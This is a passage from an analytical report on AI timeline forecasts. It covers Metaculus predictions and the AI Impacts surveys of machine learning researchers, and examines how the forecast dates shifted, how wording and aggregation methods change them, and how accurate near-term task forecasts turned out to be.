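A statistical test can also check whether forecasts move too much. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) shows that a rational person's beliefs should, on average, move only as much as their uncertainty falls. For a yes-or-no question, movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*). A forecast that goes from 50% to 70% and back has moved by 0.08, but the forecaster is as uncertain as before. Repeated swings like this suggest overreaction, though a single one can happen by chance.

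*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (Vasco Grilo, 2023) compares how much Metaculus forecasts moved with how much their uncertainty fell, which should be equal on average if forecasters update rationally. It uses the second half of the period each question had been open. Across 199 AI questions, the average movement was 0.022 and the average fall in uncertainty was 0.014, but the difference was too noisy to rule out rational updating. Because the test pools many questions, it also can't show whether forecasters overreacted on the two AGI questions.

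### Metaculus's record on AI questions

Some XPT participants thought Metaculus forecasters expected AI progress too soon. Hadshar reports that one team cited Dillon's study to support this view. Another team believed the Metaculus community was underestimating how hard it would be for one system to master several tasks, but that team also listed the community's "solid track record of accuracy" among the reasons for earlier dates.

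Dillon's evidence for the charge was weak, as he acknowledged. He used the Community Prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life. The forecasts on 41 yes-or-no questions about AI developments implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, a result that low would have had about a 2.5% chance. But AI developments tend to happen together, so the real chance was higher. The questions also all had horizons of under a year.

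He had little data on questions about dates, which are more like the AGI questions. Only seven of the 41 had resolved, six of them earlier than forecasters expected. Events that arrive early are also the first to resolve, which could make Metaculus look too pessimistic. To avoid this bias, he looked at all five events that forecasters had thought at least 75% likely to have happened by then. Only two had happened, though comments suggested that a third should have counted.

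Later studies mostly measured accuracy, often with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Grilo found an average of 0.230 on AI questions and 0.151 on all questions. In a reply covering 64 yes-or-no AI questions, Metaculus reported 0.207 and argued that this was much better than chance, since even perfectly calibrated forecasts would have done worse nearly a quarter of the time. It also found that forecasts of quantities and dates clearly beat a baseline that spread probability evenly over the range. Hobbhahn (2022), in *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?*, had found decent accuracy on 22 questions.

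*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions from a tournament with prize money and found no bias overall. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers, and these errors roughly canceled out.

More recent results for other groups also do not indicate a general bias toward early dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for AI research benchmarks were mostly accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters, experts and the public had all expected too little progress over the previous 18 months.

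None of this gives a reliable way to correct the AGI medians. When Grilo checked in 2023, only eight questions on Metaculus could be scored on forecasts made five years before they resolved. Metaculus warns that a good record on AI questions does not guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

### The strong question after 2023

The strong median was October 2031 in spring 2023 and November 2030 in the second half of 2026, but it moved a good deal in between. A copy of Metaculus' question page from February 2025 shows April 2030. A year later, 80,000 Hours reported 2033 and said that both the median and the lower quartile had risen by two years over the previous year. A copy of the page stored by the Longterm Wiki on 26 February 2026 shows April 2033.

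| Date of reading | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Wait until the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | | October 2031 | | about 8½ years |
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | about 5 years |
| February 2026 | 2029 | April 2033 | | about 7 years |
| Second half of 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 | about 4 years |

The weak median also fell during 2026, from 23 June 2028 in a copy stored in June to 3 September 2027 in the later listing. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that most individual forecasters who revised their dates during 2025 moved them later, while everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. New participants are therefore unlikely to explain all of the movement on Metaculus.

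Forecasters could have learned something between 2023 and 2026 even though the median dates in those years were similar. The February 2025 distribution can be used to estimate how far the passage of time alone would have moved the median. It gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2026, 50% by April 2030 and 75% by April 2038. If October 2026 came without AGI or any other news, the new median would be the date at which the old curve reached 62.5%, halfway between 25% and 100%, which is probably in 2033 or 2034. The actual 2026 median was seven months later than the February 2025 median but about three years earlier than this estimate.

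Similar arithmetic applies to the rise during 2025. If forecasters had given AGI about a 15% chance of arriving before February 2026, its not arriving by then would alone have moved the median from April 2030 to around 2032. This may account for most of the three-year rise, with a smaller part coming from greater pessimism about progress.

The Decoder gives no quartiles for the longer comparison, so the estimate here uses a rough model with a constant yearly chance of AGI. A median wait of 8½ years then implies about 8% a year, and a wait of four years implies about 15%. On that model, forecasters' estimate of the yearly chance nearly doubled between 2023 and 2026, while the median date moved by only a year.

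An individual could also have kept the same date because progress matched their expectations. Someone who was confident in 2023 that the work would take eight or nine years would then still say about 2031. The community was much less certain, and the middle half of its forecast spanned eleven years in February 2025. It had also gained about 400 forecasters by the second half of 2026, enough under the site's weighting that newcomers could have had a large influence on the latest median.

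## The 2022 and 2023 surveys of machine learning researchers

Machine learning researchers also brought their forecasts forward. Between summer 2022 and October 2023, the year by which they gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 to 2047, and the equivalent year for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts chose whom to contact by a fixed rule and asked almost the same questions each time, so enthusiasts could not change the result just by choosing to take part, as they can on Metaculus. But the surveys give only two readings, one from before ChatGPT and GPT-4 and one from after both.

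### How AI Impacts ran the surveys

In 2022, AI Impacts contacted a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The other half were assigned to a different survey. AI Impacts received 738 responses, a response rate of about 17%.

In 2023, AI Impacts tried to reach everyone who had published the year before in any of six venues: the original two, the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 of the addresses failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) responded.

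The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that AI Impacts first tested whether offering payment would raise the response rate. It offered $50 to one randomly chosen group of 1,003 researchers and nothing to another group of the same size. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. The survey took about 16 minutes. Invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, which gave people with strong views on AI risk less reason to respond or decline because of those views.

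With response rates of 15% and 17%, the results could be biased, though such rates are not unusual for this kind of survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and suggested a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to over 20,000 people. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, notes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that another recent survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%.

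To check the 2023 sample for bias, Grace and colleagues compared public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. The share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Neither citation count nor time in the field had a significant effect on HLMI forecasts, so the shortage of senior researchers probably had little effect on the results. A bias of the same size in both years would also largely cancel out when comparing 2022 with 2023.

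No respondent saw every question. The surveys randomly assigned most people the HLMI question and a smaller number the FAOL question. The HLMI question received 461 usable answers in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023, while the FAOL question received 202 and 774. Because assignment was random, differences between the two groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the large gap between HLMI and FAOL dates.

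In 2023, each respondent also estimated when four tasks from a list of 39 would become feasible for AI, which gave about 250 estimates per task. The tasks included folding laundry, writing a high school history essay and winning the World Series of Poker. AI Impacts counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to.

The questions about dates came in two forms, assigned by a separate random draw. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event (the fixed-probabilities framing), and the other half gave the probability of the event within set numbers of years (the fixed-years framing). The published dates combine answers from both framings, but the significance tests use only the fixed-probabilities answers.

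### How far the dates moved

The survey's 10% and 50% dates, with those from an earlier round in 2016, were as follows:

| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Some of these dates depend slightly on how the data are handled. AI Impacts originally reported 2059 as the HLMI date from the 2022 survey, and Grace and colleagues explain that small changes to the code and data cleaning moved it to 2060. They also give the 2016 FAOL date as 2136 in one place and 2138 in another.

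Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test to check whether the shifts between 2022 and 2023 could be due to chance. The test compares the averages of two groups after discarding the highest and lowest answers in each. An ordinary average would be useless because they recorded 2023 answers of "never" as 100 million years.

The average wait until a 50% chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years, p = .0001). The average wait until a 50% chance of FAOL was 37.5 years shorter (confidence interval 13 to 62 years, p = .0052). Because these are differences in waiting time, about a year of each is the time that passed between the surveys.

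Both tests indicate that the fall among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities framing is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the FAOL shift is much less certain than its direction, since the interval ranges from a modest revision to one of six decades. The 13-year and 48-year shifts in the combined dates also include the fixed-years answers, for which Grace and colleagues report no such test.

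Respondents in the FAOL group also estimated when four occupations could be automated, and all four combined estimates were earlier than in 2022. The largest change was for AI researchers, at about 25 years, according to AI Impacts. In the fixed-probabilities half, the expected wait fell by about 22 years for AI researchers, 6 for surgeons and 3.5 for retail salespeople, and hardly changed for truck drivers.

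### Why single tasks moved by only a year

AI Impacts asked about 32 of the tasks in both years. The 50% date moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average shift was 1.0 year earlier. Grace and colleagues report a standard error of 0.18 years for this average, although a standard deviation of 2.0 across 32 tasks would normally imply about 0.35. Even with the larger standard error, an average shift of zero is unlikely if the tasks are roughly independent.

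Most of the tasks were already close, which limited how much sooner respondents could expect them. In 2023, respondents expected all but six of the 39 to be feasible within ten years, and a task that is eight years away cannot move 13 years closer. So although the average shift of one year is much smaller than the shifts of 13 and 48 years, it doesn't necessarily mean that researchers barely changed their expectations for the next decade while changing their minds about the distant future.

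A fairer comparison uses the wait, counted from the year of the survey:

| Forecast | Wait in 2022 | Wait in 2023 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 7 years | 4 years | 43% |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 38 years | 24 years | 37% |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 28 years | 14 years | 50% |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 142 years | 93 years | 35% |

By this measure, the 13-year and 48-year shifts are almost the same size, because each cut the wait by a little over a third. The 10% date for HLMI moved by only two years, but its wait fell by at least as large a share. That share is approximate, because rounding to whole years makes a large difference when the waits are only four and seven years.

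If the wait for a nearby task also fell by 35%, a task that was seven years away in 2022, with a 50% date of 2029, would be about 4.5 years away in 2023. Its 50% date would be mid-2027, a year and a half earlier. The same reduction would move the date of a task five years away by about nine months. An average shift of 1.0 year is therefore about what one would expect if researchers had shortened all their waits in roughly the same proportion.

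This does not explain why 11 tasks moved later, although many of those shifts may be noise. For most tasks, the difference between the years was too small to distinguish from chance. In the fixed-probabilities half, only seven of the 32 tasks had a p-value below .05, and chance alone would produce one or two. All seven moved toward shorter waits.

| Task | Reduction in average wait |
|---|---|
| Write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 6.1 years |
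| Give good answers to factual questions with no settled answer | 5.0 years |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 3.5 years |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a person | 2.7 years |
| Translate speech in a new language after learning from subtitled films | 2.7 years |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, using the web | 2.3 years |
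| Make a realistic video of a scene from a new angle | 1.9 years |

The average predicted wait grew most for working out the physical laws of a virtual world, by 3.5 years (p = .058). The wait for proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals was nearly identical in both years.

AI Impacts kept every task from the 2016 survey, including any that its own researchers thought AI had already done. Respondents who thought a task was already feasible could hardly move their date earlier, which would also reduce the average shift.

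### Earlier surveys in 2016 and 2019

The 13-year shift in the HLMI date stands out because the date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, a period that included the release of GPT-3. The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 38 over that period, but six years of that drop came from the time between the surveys.

The FAOL forecast has been less steady. Its 50% date moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023, so more than half of the recent fall reversed the previous rise. The 2023 date was 22 years earlier than the 2016 one. Only 97 people answered the question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, and the 2022 date may have been high partly by chance. As with the weak AGI question on Metaculus, the size of the fall depends heavily on the starting point.

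The 10% dates changed less over the longer period from 2016 to 2023, and in 2023 they were still slightly later than in 2016. Respondents in 2016 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and respondents in 2023 gave it the same chance by 2027. The 10% date for FAOL was one year later in 2023 than in 2016.

Many of the narrower forecasts also moved later after 2016. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks in the 2016 survey with those in the later rounds and found that 15 had later dates and three had earlier ones. Dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople were also later, while the date for AI researchers was earlier. Some of the shift to later dates is expected, because a median date moves later as years pass without the event.

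In between, another team surveyed the same research community for *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). The team contacted everyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018 and received 524 responses, a rate of 20%, most of them in September and October 2019. It used 289 of the responses for its forecast of human-level machine intelligence.

The respondents' 50% date was 2060. To compare this with the 2016 survey, Zhang and colleagues recalculated that survey's date with their own averaging method, which gave 2058 instead of 2061. They found no significant difference between the two sets of forecasts.

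However, the definition had changed. Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, while HLMI requires machines to do every task, and more cheaply as well. The 2019 event should be easier to reach, so a date two years later could mean that researchers had become somewhat more pessimistic, or that respondents paid little attention to the exact definition.

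Zhang and colleagues also went back to the 352 people who had answered in 2016 and gave them the original HLMI definition. They could match the answers of 49 people across the two surveys. The date by which the group gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant.

This small group is the only one in these surveys that shows how the same people's answers changed over time. A change of 14 years among 49 people can easily be noise, so the 13-year fall between 2022 and 2023 is convincing mainly because it comes from hundreds of answers in the first year and well over a thousand in the second.

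The two research teams reached different conclusions about individual tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that several forecast dates had moved earlier by 2019. The date for an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the surveyed researchers also expected AI to build LEGO sets and compose a Top 40 song sooner than before. Researchers may have become more optimistic by 2019 and then less so by 2022, but the teams' different methods of averaging could also have contributed to the difference.

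### Whether the sample changed

The 2023 survey sampled researchers from six venues, four of which the 2022 survey had not used, so a change in who answered could have shifted the results.

To check this, Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 answers of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, about 58% of participants, with those of people from the added venues. The two groups' 50% dates differed by only a quarter of a year for HLMI and by 6.3 years for FAOL. Even if the whole FAOL difference had pushed the 2023 date earlier, about 42 years of the 48-year shift would remain.

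Forecasts for the tasks shifted by only 1.0 year on average, so even a small difference between the groups could explain the shift. Averaged over all 32 tasks, the groups differed by about a tenth of a year, which is too little to have produced it. The exceptions were beating professional testers at every Atari game, where the groups differed by 4.5 years, and telephone banking, where they differed by 1.3 years.

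A change in where respondents had studied could not explain the full shift in the HLMI date either. In 2023, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else, and they made up about 39% of those whose region was known. Even if the sample had gone from having no Asian-educated researchers in 2022 to consisting entirely of them in 2023, the date would have moved by only about 11 years.

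Other differences between the rounds are harder to rule out as causes of the change in forecasts. Only 73% of the 2022 respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023. If those who left early in 2022 expected HLMI unusually soon, their absence would have made the 2022 date too late. AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of the questions, and the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates suggests that earlier questions may influence later answers.

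The surveyed population also changed, because the 2022 survey went to people who had published in 2021 and the 2023 survey to people who had published in 2022. People who entered the field because of recent progress might forecast earlier dates than people who were leaving it. But one year's turnover is unlikely to explain a 13-year shift, particularly as time in the field made no significant difference to HLMI forecasts. Most of the shift probably reflects changed opinions within the research community, but without a group of respondents who answered both surveys, the results cannot show how many individuals changed their minds or by how much.

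### How much of the shift GPT-4 could explain

The release of GPT-4 was one of many events in the fourteen months between the surveys. Grace and colleagues list the launches of ChatGPT, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing AI Chat and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI announced GPT-4. The Center for AI Safety published a short statement on AI risk later that year.

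The surveys measure the combined effect of all this. GPT-4 might account for most of the 13-year change or very little of it, and the two dates don't show which. A survey in February 2023, after ChatGPT's release and before GPT-4's announcement, would have helped separate the effects of ChatGPT and other earlier events from those of GPT-4 and later ones.

Some of the shift may be a delayed reaction to events before the first survey. By the time researchers began answering in June 2022, Google had described PaLM and the Metaculus median for strong AGI had dropped by more than a decade, but the researchers' HLMI date was still almost the same as in 2016. Perhaps the models of spring 2022 didn't impress them, or perhaps many had not yet thought through what those models meant for HLMI timelines. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had previously thought a great deal about when something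 like HLMI would arrive. If ChatGPT's popularity made researchers consider the question properly for the first time, their new dates would reflect several years of progress at once.

The pattern across tasks offers a little more evidence on whether language models were the main cause. If they were, forecast dates for language tasks should have moved more than those for robotics. Five of the seven tasks with clear changes involve writing, answering questions or handling speech, while the average expected waits for folding laundry and building LEGO sets barely changed. But the expected wait for a robot that could win a 5 km race fell by 3.5 years, and it is hard to see how GPT-4 could have caused that.

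The expected waits for AI to write high school essays and simple Python programs, which language models could already produce, fell by only 1.2 and 2.5 years, and neither change was statistically significant. Respondents in 2022 may have expected both so soon that their forecasts had little room to fall further. ChatGPT could also write essays and code, so even a clear shift on these tasks would not distinguish ChatGPT's effect from GPT-4's.

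Grace and colleagues found that the average probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes from HLMI, such as human extinction, fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the median stayed at 5%. This is some evidence that the public debate around the open letters, including the Center for AI Safety's warning about AI risk, did not make researchers more alarmed in general. Greater alarm would probably have raised these estimates. Researchers could still have taken the idea of early HLMI from the letters without accepting the warnings.

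Respondents' reports about their own specialties changed little between 2022 and 2023. The share who said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. The shift in HLMI dates therefore seems to fit better with researchers reacting to a few prominent systems that most of them had not built, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, than with a widespread feeling that their own areas had suddenly sped up. This inference is indirect, because the question did not ask about HLMI dates.

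### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran another round of the survey in December 2024 but took a long time to publish the results. In October 2025, Grace wrote in AI Impacts' FAQ that they were "coming soon". In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large survey of experts. The 2024 report was out by October 2026, when Todd cited it.

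More than 1,000 researchers took part. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Respondents in 2023 had expected the same kind of achievement in 27 years, or around 2050. The two figures may not come from the same calculation, so the four-year difference is only weak evidence that researchers had become more pessimistic about mathematics. But the figures don't suggest that another year of seeing GPT-4 and its successors had led researchers to expect this achievement sooner.

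Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date given by the 2024 respondents, although formal validation could take several years. If the result holds, the respondents expected much slower progress on this task than AI made, even 21 months after GPT-4's release. This one task cannot show whether their date for HLMI was also too late, or whether that date had continued to get earlier after 2023.

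## How far the survey result depends on wording and calculation

The survey's 2047 date for HLMI is calculated from about 1,700 people's answers. Depending on how the questions are worded and how the answers are combined, the same survey gives dates for human-level AI from 2040 to 2116. The shift to an earlier date between 2022 and 2023 is more reliable, because AI Impacts asked the same questions and did nearly the same arithmetic both times.

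### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gives three points on a curve, under either the fixed-probabilities or the fixed-years framing. The fixed-years version of the HLMI question uses 10, 20 and 40 years, while for other milestones the last figure is 50 years. Grace and colleagues say this mismatch began as a mistake in an earlier survey and that they kept it for consistency.

A program then fits a gamma distribution to the three points. The gamma has two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually misses the third. If a respondent gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the program picks the curve F with the smallest value of

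(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))².

AI Impacts then averages the curves year by year and publishes the date at which the mean reaches 50%. An alternative is to use the median probability for each year.

Three invented respondents show how much this can matter. Ann expects a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI in 5, 15 and 35 years. Ben says 6, 20 and 46 years, and Cara says 63, 200 and 464. Gamma curves fit all three sets of answers almost exactly, and give these chances:

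| HLMI within | Ann | Ben | Cara | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 31% | 21% | 0% | 17% | 21% |
| 20 years | 65% | 50% | 1% | 39% | 50% |
| 27 years | 80% | 66% | 2% | 50% | 66% |
| 40 years | 94% | 85% | 5% | 61% | 85% |
| 100 years | 100% | 100% | 21% | 73% | 100% |

The median of the curves reaches 50% after 20 years and the mean after 27, so the same answers in a 2023 survey would give either 2043 or 2050. The gap is far wider at 80%, which the median reaches after 36 years and the mean after 164. The mean takes so long because it cannot reach 80% until Cara's curve has risen to about 40%.

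If Cara answered "never" instead of 200 years, the mean probability would reach 50% after 28 years instead of 27. Averaging probabilities therefore limits how far one very late answer can move the result. Averaging the years themselves would not work. The mean of 15, 20 and 200 years is 78 years, but it would be 33 million years if Cara's 200 were replaced with the 100 million that stood for "never" in 2023.

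### Naming the years or naming the probabilities

In 2023, respondents asked to give years for set probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for set years put it 34 years away. Respondents were randomly assigned to one of the two questions, so a difference that large must come mostly from the wording.

The effect of wording also appears in the raw answers, before any curve is fitted. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis for AI Impacts, Adamczewski (2024) reports that respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 20. Respondents who were instead asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median answer of 30%, and the median reached 50% only when the question was about 40 years.

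This effect also appeared in the 2016 survey. Alexander gives the example of a question about sorting images of unfamiliar objects into groups. Researchers said 2020 when asked what year AI would have a 50% chance of doing this, but they also said 50% when asked for the chance that AI could do it by 2026. He suspects that many respondents had never considered such questions and made up an opinion on the spot, so small changes in wording had large effects.

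Grace and colleagues reply that even the longer wait of 34 years is shorter than the 37 years that the 2022 survey gave with both wordings combined. That is a demanding comparison, since it sets the later-sounding wording from 2023 against a mixture from 2022. A more direct one is possible, because Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, published the 2022 results for each wording separately:

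| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents name the years | 29 | 17 | −12 |
| Respondents name the probabilities | 46 | 34 | −12 |
| Both combined | 37 | 24 | −13 |

The wait fell by 12 years under each wording. People gave dates 17 years later when the question named the years, in both surveys, so the wording seems to have had about the same effect each time. But the fall was 41% of the shorter wait, compared with 26% of the longer one.

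### Tasks and occupations

Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the answer far more. The 2023 dates for HLMI and FAOL, two nearly identical events, are about 70 years apart.

Part of the gap may come from the questions that preceded FAOL. One of them asked respondents to name an existing job that they thought would be among the last to be automated, and to estimate when that would happen. Respondents most often suggested computing and mathematical jobs (91 suggestions), followed by jobs in the sciences (77). Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. Grace and colleagues did not test this, for example by asking some people about FAOL first.

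The survey also contains a rough third estimate. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If someone has worked in an area for five years and thinks it has covered a quarter of the distance, a constant pace implies 15 more years. The median projection was 19 years, which is close to the 24-year wait for HLMI and much shorter than the 93-year wait for FAOL. Most respondents reported that progress had accelerated, so assuming a constant pace probably overstates the wait for their own areas. But reaching human level in speech recognition or reinforcement learning is not the same as doing every task, and Grace and colleagues say there is no clear way to infer one from the other, so the estimate gives the HLMI date only a little support.

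### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question. He pools the answers, giving each wording equal weight, and takes the median of the curves instead of the mean. He also replaces the gamma with flexible curves that pass through all three of a respondent's points. His results for 2023 look quite different from the original ones:

| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
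|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His figure of 2110 for FAOL under the original method is slightly earlier than the published 2116.

The type of curve contributes very little to these differences, even though Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the gamma fits are extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. The fitting rule allows this because it treats an error of a few percentage points the same near 99% as near 50%, although moving from 90% to 99.98% raises the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1. Yet the combined curve barely changes when Adamczewski uses a better rule or a different family of curves, and he says he does not fully understand why. Part of the reason may be that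 when the gamma curve badly misses one of a respondent's points, it is always the 10% or 90% point, so the midpoint stays close to the respondent's answer.

The 50% date moves from 2047 to 2073 almost entirely because of pooling. When Adamczewski applies his method to HLMI and FAOL separately, the 50% dates are very close to the published ones. Taking medians mostly narrows the spread, as with Ann, Ben and Cara. This is why his 80% date is earlier than the original one for HLMI, even though his 50% date is 26 years later.

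Adamczewski has moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement and very low confidence that the median is. One reasonable objection to pooling is that a date halfway between two groups who disagree by 70 years may describe the opinion of neither. Adamczewski answers that the original analysis already combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree. He adds that publishing two results lets readers pick the one they like. He checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey, and seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, leaving out the FAOL date in the 2110s, and one gave both.

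He most strongly recommends showing how much the respondents disagree. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave chances of full automation ranging from 1% to 60%. The narrow band around the published HLMI curve can mislead people because it shows how precisely the survey estimates the average, not how widely opinions vary. Respondents may not have known how divided they were. When Grace and colleagues asked some of them how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, only 10% answered "a lot".

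Adamczewski finds that one large group of respondents gives FAOL a probability near zero for 2080 and 2100, while another gives it a probability near 100%. The average lies between the two groups and rises slowly around the point where it crosses 50%. Under the original method, it takes 59 years to rise from 20% to 50% for FAOL, compared with 16 for HLMI. An equal rise in everyone's probabilities would therefore move the FAOL date nearly four times as far as the HLMI date. The published changes of 48 and 13 years have almost exactly that ratio, so the larger change for FAOL need not mean that researchers changed their minds more about occupations than about tasks.

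### The level and the change

Whether 2047 is a sound estimate and whether researchers' dates really moved by about 13 years are separate questions. The survey's own results are a reason not to take the 2047 date literally. Grace and colleagues write that if unimportant changes of wording shift answers this much, even the averages are not an accurate guide. Katja Grace also calls the forecasts "rough estimates" in AI Impacts' FAQ, where she defends the survey's methods. The date can safely be read only as the average answer from researchers who answered one particular question, half of them in each wording.

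The change between the surveys depends less on the method, because an error that shifts both surveys' dates by the same amount in the same direction cancels out. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the same procedure of fitting gamma curves and giving each person's curve equal weight. The fall also appears without the curves. The 12.5-year drop in the significance test comes from people's direct answers to the 50% question and is almost the same as the 12-year drop from the fitted curves.

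The calculations differed in one step, the treatment of "never" answers. In 2022, AI Impacts replaced "never" with the largest number of years that any other respondent had given, and in 2023 with 100 million years. This should hardly matter, as Cara's case suggests, and Grace and colleagues report that the number they chose made little difference to their 2023 analysis. Any effect would have made the 2023 date later and the fall smaller.

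The forecast date moved 11 to 13 years earlier, though the exact size of the change is less certain than the fact that it moved. It moved by 11 years both among people who named years (from 2051 to 2040) and among people who named probabilities (from 2068 to 2057), while the combined date moved by 13. Rounding explains some of the difference, as does a later revision that moved the combined 2022 date by a year.

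Nobody appears to have published a reanalysis like Adamczewski's that also covers 2022, so there is no earlier figure to compare with his 2073. Someone could produce one, since AI Impacts has released the 2022 answers and Adamczewski has released his code. The pooled date would probably turn out to have fallen by more than 13 years, because it would include some of the much larger drop in FAOL. But this is a guess, and a pooled median can change in unexpected ways when opinion is split into camps.

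### How the near-term forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet score the HLMI forecasts, but some of the survey's forecasts for single tasks are old enough to check. Levermore (2023) judged that AI had reached ten of the milestones by March 2023, compared with the nine that the 2016 respondents had expected. He gave their forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, somewhat better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Their score would have been 0.26 if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything correspondingly sooner.

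Alexander's assessment, published in June 2023, also found no consistent bias in 2016. By his count, six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six later. The 2022 forecasts did much worse. AI had already reached nine of the 32 milestones by the time he wrote, all of them earlier than respondents had expected:

| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Year achieved, according to Alexander |
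|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Sort images of unfamiliar objects into groups | 2020–21 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions using the web | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the web | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
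| Answer factual questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a good high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

AI had done the first three before the 2022 survey began. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat strong players at Texas hold 'em, including a former World Series champion, but the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to need another five years to do this. Alexander considers whether these were trick questions, since people may not expect a survey to ask about things that have already happened. He looks separately at five tasks that ChatGPT was the first system to do, according to the judges he used. Respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years, and ChatGPT came out within four months of the survey's close.

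The survey counted a task as feasible once a leading lab could manage it within a year. If the judges were right, all five tasks were therefore already feasible when respondents answered.

The count of nine is a one-sided test, because no forecast could yet have proved too optimistic by June 2023. The earliest date forecast in 2022 was 2024, for beating the best human players at the video game *Angry Birds*. A fairer test is to count the tasks achieved so early that respondents had given them less than a 10% chance. Eight of the nine meet that standard, while well-calibrated forecasters should see about three at most among 32 tasks. But one system produced five of the eight, so those five are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones. The grading is also subjective. Alexander's table for 2016 marks two further tasks as achieved, making video from a new angle and transcribing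 accented speech, while his table for 2022 marks both as still undone.

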